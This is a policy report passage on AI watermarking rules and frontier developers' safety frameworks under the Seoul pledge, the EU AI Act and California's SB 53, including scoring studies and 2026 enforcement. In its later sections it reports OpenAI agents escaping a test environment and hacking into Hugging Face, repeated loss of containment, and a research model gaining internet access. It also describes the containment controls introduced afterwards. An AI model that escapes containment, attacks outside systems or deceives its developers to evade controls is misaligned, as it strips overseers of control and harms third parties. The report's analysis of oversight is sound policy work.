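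The case for an effect is much stronger for text. According to Search Engine Journal, by September 2024 OpenAI had dropped its plan to watermark ChatGPT's output, after a survey found that almost 30% of users would use ChatGPT less if it added watermarks. OpenAI has now signed a code that requires text watermarks. Anthropic's new models have carried them since August, and the company says it made the change to comply with the AI Act. The technique was already available, so the law mainly changed the cost of using it. A company that is alone in watermarking its text may lose customers to rivals, but that risk is much smaller when its main rivals must start on the same day. A shared date therefore lowers C, the extra cost of a working control in the first section's inequality.

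The effect reaches beyond Europe, because Anthropic marks text and files wherever it offers Claude, as Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reports. But California's transparency rules took effect in the same week, and China has required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025. A before-and-after comparison cannot separate their influence from the EU's, although Anthropic cites the European law. It also cannot show what was done by smaller companies, which mostly lacked marks in 2025.

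### A mark and a deceived reader

A test for watermarks measures harm less directly than a test of car exhaust, which measures the pollution itself. Suppose, using invented figures, that 70% of fake pictures carry a mark when they leave the generator, 60% of those marks survive sharing, and platforms detect and display half of those that remain. Viewers would then see a label on 21% of the fakes. The share would be lower for deliberate deception, because a forger can choose a generator that adds no mark. Rijsbosch and colleagues expect this to get easier as free models become small enough to run at home.

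IPTC notes that fact-checkers still have to upload a picture to each company's detector in turn. The code gives signatories until 2 February 2027 to connect their detectors, for example by adding a public signpost to each picture that shows which detector to use. Platforms could then check pictures automatically. But the code only encourages platforms to keep metadata, and a hidden mark doesn't help viewers unless someone displays it.

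A mark also doesn't show whether the content is true. Axios points out that a press release written by a person could carry Claude's watermark if the press office used Claude to tidy or translate it. A real photograph with a false caption carries no mark. People who learn to treat labels as warnings may distrust the press release and trust the photograph more.

People do seem to react to labels. Uuk's newsletter cites Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge, who points to evidence that engagement with media drops significantly once people know that AI made it. This does not establish that labels reduce deception, since people may scroll past a harmless AI illustration and still believe a fake video. To test that, researchers would have to show people the same fakes with and without a label and ask what they believed. Lower engagement also gives honest publishers a reason to avoid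 labels, which they can lawfully leave off text that an editor has reviewed.

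## Safety documents from frontier AI developers: summit pledges, the EU code and California's law

Outsiders rarely see how a company tests an AI model before release or what it does when the results are bad. Governments have therefore asked developers of the most capable models, known as frontier models, to put their safety plans in writing. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published account of how it will assess and limit severe risks from these models.

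Most frameworks contain conditional promises. For example, a developer might promise to test whether each new model can guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus. If a model can, the developer would store its weights (the numbers that training produces, which a thief could copy) more securely and withhold the model until filters block such requests. The test, the extra security and the decision to wait are working controls, and the framework is the document that promises them.

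The table compares three dates for developers' safety documents. Its main sources are *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025), a copy of the Californian law; *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025); and *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

| | Seoul pledge | EU AI Act and its code of practice | California's SB 53 |
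|---|---|---|---|
| Date | February 2025 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 |
| What developers must write | A safety framework | A safety and security framework, kept up to date | A framework, a report on each new model, and regular summaries of risks from internal use |
| Who sees it | The public | The EU's AI Office | The public, except for the summaries, which go to a state office in confidence |
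| If it is missing or ignored | No legal penalty | Fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million; limits on selling the model | Fine of up to $1 million per violation |

The EU duties cover general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. The framework applies to those that pose the most serious risks. Signing the code of practice is one way for a developer to show that it complies.

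### The pledge for Paris

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Stelling and colleagues count twelve companies that published one. Six other signatories, including France's Mistral AI and China's Zhipu AI, had still not published one when their study came out in December 2025.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* dates the first of the twelve frameworks to 2023, before the Seoul summit, so the pledge did not create all of them. But Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere and the Abu Dhabi company G42 all published theirs within about a week of the Paris summit, which suggests that the deadline prompted them. A deadline with no penalty can apparently still get a document written when other companies and the press are watching.

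Elon Musk's company xAI had only a draft safety framework ready for the Paris summit, with specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds in tests of cyberattack skills. It released the model without a model card, the usual report on a model's tests, although it had committed to sharing its results. The final framework, published in August, omitted the thresholds. It isn't clear whether xAI dropped them because of Grok 4's scores, but thresholds do little to limit risk if a company can remove them after its model exceeds them.

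### Scoring the promises

Stelling and colleagues at the research group SaferAI scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scored 0% on a criterion it did not mention and 100% on one it met to the highest possible standard. Firm promises scored higher than phrases like "may consider". One or two researchers proposed the scores, and two others reviewed them all.

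Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, just ahead of OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest, at 8%, and the median was 18%. The last column below shows what a company would score if it copied the best promise any of the twelve had made on each criterion.

| Area | Highest score | Median | Best promises combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 32% | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 28% | 17% | 39% |
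| Reducing risks | 41% | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 49% | 20% | 75% |
| **Overall** | **34%** | **18%** | **54%** |

Some of the lowest scores were on basic items. No company scored above 10% for having a process to identify kinds of risk not already listed. All scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would accept, and many thresholds relied on unmeasurable terms such as "severe". Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. To address the risk of losing control of a model, most companies described research they hoped to do instead of safeguards.

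The low scores are partly due to the benchmark, since aviation had decades of accidents to learn from. But a company that added its competitors' practices to its own could score 54%, three times the median, which suggests that much of the gap isn't technical.

The scores measure only the text of the frameworks, so a company that ignored its own detailed framework would still do well. Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind, whereas AI Lab Watch, which also considers what companies do, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third, and discloses this conflict of interest. The study scored Anthropic's policy from May 2025, which the company has since replaced.

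### California puts a price on broken promises

SB 53 goes further than the Seoul pledge because it requires a developer to follow its own framework. The strictest duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The framework must cover ten subjects, including outside assessment, the security of unreleased weights, and risks from models that only the company's staff use. When the company releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results.

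The law also protects employees responsible for safety who report a danger or a violation. This protection could be the most useful part of the law, because these employees may know whether the company ran the tests it describes.

California's maximum penalty is small, however. Lawmakers cut it from $10 million to $1 million during amendments, according to a California Assembly analysis. Suppose a developer's framework commits it to delay a model until it fixes a flaw, and the delay would cost, say, $40 million. Even if the state were certain to find out, one $1 million penalty would persuade the developer to wait only if it already expected releasing the flawed model to cost it at least $39 million. The state could, however, count several violations. The EU's maximum for a company with a turnover of $20 billion would be $600 million.

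Making promises enforceable also gives companies a reason to promise less. "We may consider pausing development" is safer for a company to write than "we will pause development", because it can hardly be broken. Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act similarly gave some managers a reason not to admit to weak financial controls.

The advocacy group ARI objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and depends on the press, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The text of the law supports this objection, since the state's Office of Emergency Services receives reports but has no power under the law to inspect a company or test a model.

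*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment think tank, is more favourable. It describes the law as a way to collect evidence for better rules later, but says California needs to strengthen independent evaluation and make sure it learns enough about serious incidents. Some of the contributors have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or the Office of Emergency Services, so they know the subject well but have a stake in it. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on published safety documents, despite the federal government's opposition to state laws.

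### Revisions that readers can't see

Companies can also weaken a framework by editing it later. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected 43 versions of the twelve companies' frameworks and traced 710 commitments from one version to the next. About 75% of the changes weakened or removed a commitment.

Zhu then checked whether a reader could learn of each change from the developer's announcement or list of changes. In 64% of cases, the reader could not tell which commitment had changed and in what direction. The figure falls to 30% if a vague reference to the type of commitment is enough. Developers failed to identify 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one. If carelessness were the only cause, the two rates should be about equal, so the difference fits Meyer and Rowan's idea that organisations keep up appearances while their actual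 practice differs.

The study's findings should be read with some caution. A language model did the first round of classification, Zhu individually reviewed about a third of the results, and no second person classified the changes independently. The study also counted a commitment as weaker if it became stricter in one respect and looser in another, which raises the 75% figure. Some weakening is reasonable, for example when a company drops a test that turned out to be useless.

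SB 53 partly addresses silent edits. A large developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, but it doesn't have to list what changed. Suppose a company replaces "an outside laboratory will test every model" with "we may invite outside testing" and says it updated its approach to reflect experience. That could pass as a justification, and only someone who had saved the old version would notice the change. Zhu recommends requiring a full list of changes. Anthropic already publishes a marked-up copy of each new version of its main safety policy, and in one revision Zhu checked, the markings showed all five material changes.

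Anthropic also published the clearest example of a document written for the law. In December 2025, weeks before SB 53 took effect, it released a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which repeats the law's rule on changes almost word for word. Stelling and colleagues scored the company's older, voluntary policy instead because it was more comprehensive. By July 2026 the compliance framework was in its fourth version. Anthropic lists the changes but has withdrawn the three earlier versions, so readers can't check the list against them.

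### The AI Office's first requests

The EU's duties for general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Its new powers let it demand documents, evaluate a model directly, order changes and impose fines (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese news outlet Yicai). The power to evaluate a model matters most here because it lets officials compare what a developer wrote with how its model behaves, which California's emergency office can't do.

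In 2025, the year the duties began, several developers added sections to their frameworks on manipulation, models that pursue their own goals and models that copy themselves. The EU code may have prompted some of these additions, but models were also becoming more capable, which would explain them equally well.

According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its powers. By then it had an urgent case to consider, because OpenAI had disclosed on 21 July that its AI agents had broken out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company's blog post.

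*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that on 11 September a Commission spokesman told developers to get "their house in order" and said that the EU could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. In October, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) described the incidents as the first real test of the rules. A request for information obliges a company to commit itself to an answer, but the result is still more documents.

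### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days, and that OpenAI found out only when Hugging Face told it. It also alleges that OpenAI deliberately left out safeguards when it tested experimental models, broke its own internal policies and missed earlier signs that agents had escaped. According to the complaint, the company has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

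OpenAI's framework had covered this danger. It scored highest of the twelve for identifying risks, partly because it listed several ways a model might escape control, including by undermining safeguards. The incident shows that a company can describe a risk unusually well and still fail to contain it, though one incident does not prove that the scores are useless.

The complaint's title page cites two general laws but not SB 53. One is the state's unfair competition law, which covers unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices. The other covers public nuisances, meaning conduct that endangers the community. SB 53 could still play a part in the case because the first law lets the state rely on breaches of other laws. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices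 and give up any profits from the risky ones, which could cost the company far more than $1 million.

SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report the attack. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, but most categories of incident require a death, an injury or harm from a catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in damage. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this greatly increases the risk of a catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. Lawyers could dispute whether the July attack qualifies. While amending the bill, lawmakers had narrowed some of these categories to incidents that cause actual harm.

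Bonta also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than blog posts, other public material and redacted messages. OpenAI replies that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI developer has identified. The company says it has published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and shared information with the Attorney General's office. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

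Published safety documents may still help the state. Part of Bonta's case is that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, which the state can show only by comparing public statements with the facts. A promise can therefore serve as evidence after an accident it did nothing to prevent, but this gives companies another reason to keep their promises vague.

### Pauses and their causes

The largest changes in practice in 2026 did not coincide with any of the three dates. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. Axios had reported an earlier two-week pause of some training in August.

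OpenAI says that after the autumn pause it cut off live internet access during frontier training and set its strongest models to test the containment continually. It says a central system can now stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Besides these working controls, the company says it introduced safety cases, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough. A safety case can also work as a control if a reviewer is able to reject it, and OpenAI says it now requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff and then to release.

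The incidents most likely caused these changes. The first pause came four weeks after OpenAI disclosed the attack, and the second followed directly from another containment failure. Regulators may have contributed, since the AI Office gained its powers only 12 days after the disclosure, and the Commission's spokesman mentioned recalls nine days before the September pause. If so, firms were responding to enforcement, or the fear of it, more than to a compliance deadline. The precedent from American healthcare is discouraging, since Kwon and Johnson found no detectable benefit from security spending that came after a breach. AI developers may learn more from failures than hospitals do, but it is too early to tell.

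On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how reliably a model does what its developers intend). Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and none of the three sets of rules contained a date that would explain it. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. That estimate does not measure what Anthropic might achieve in the six weeks, such as making its model weights harder to steal.

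It will be difficult to measure what the legal dates themselves changed. Few companies train models large enough to be covered by SB 53, and probably only a handful of those fall just below its $500 million revenue limit, so there are too few for the kind of comparison that researchers made under Section 404. Public records won't help much either, because the summaries of risks from internal use and the incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymized, aggregated information on incidents each year, but readers will not be able to match an incident to the framework that was supposed to prevent it.
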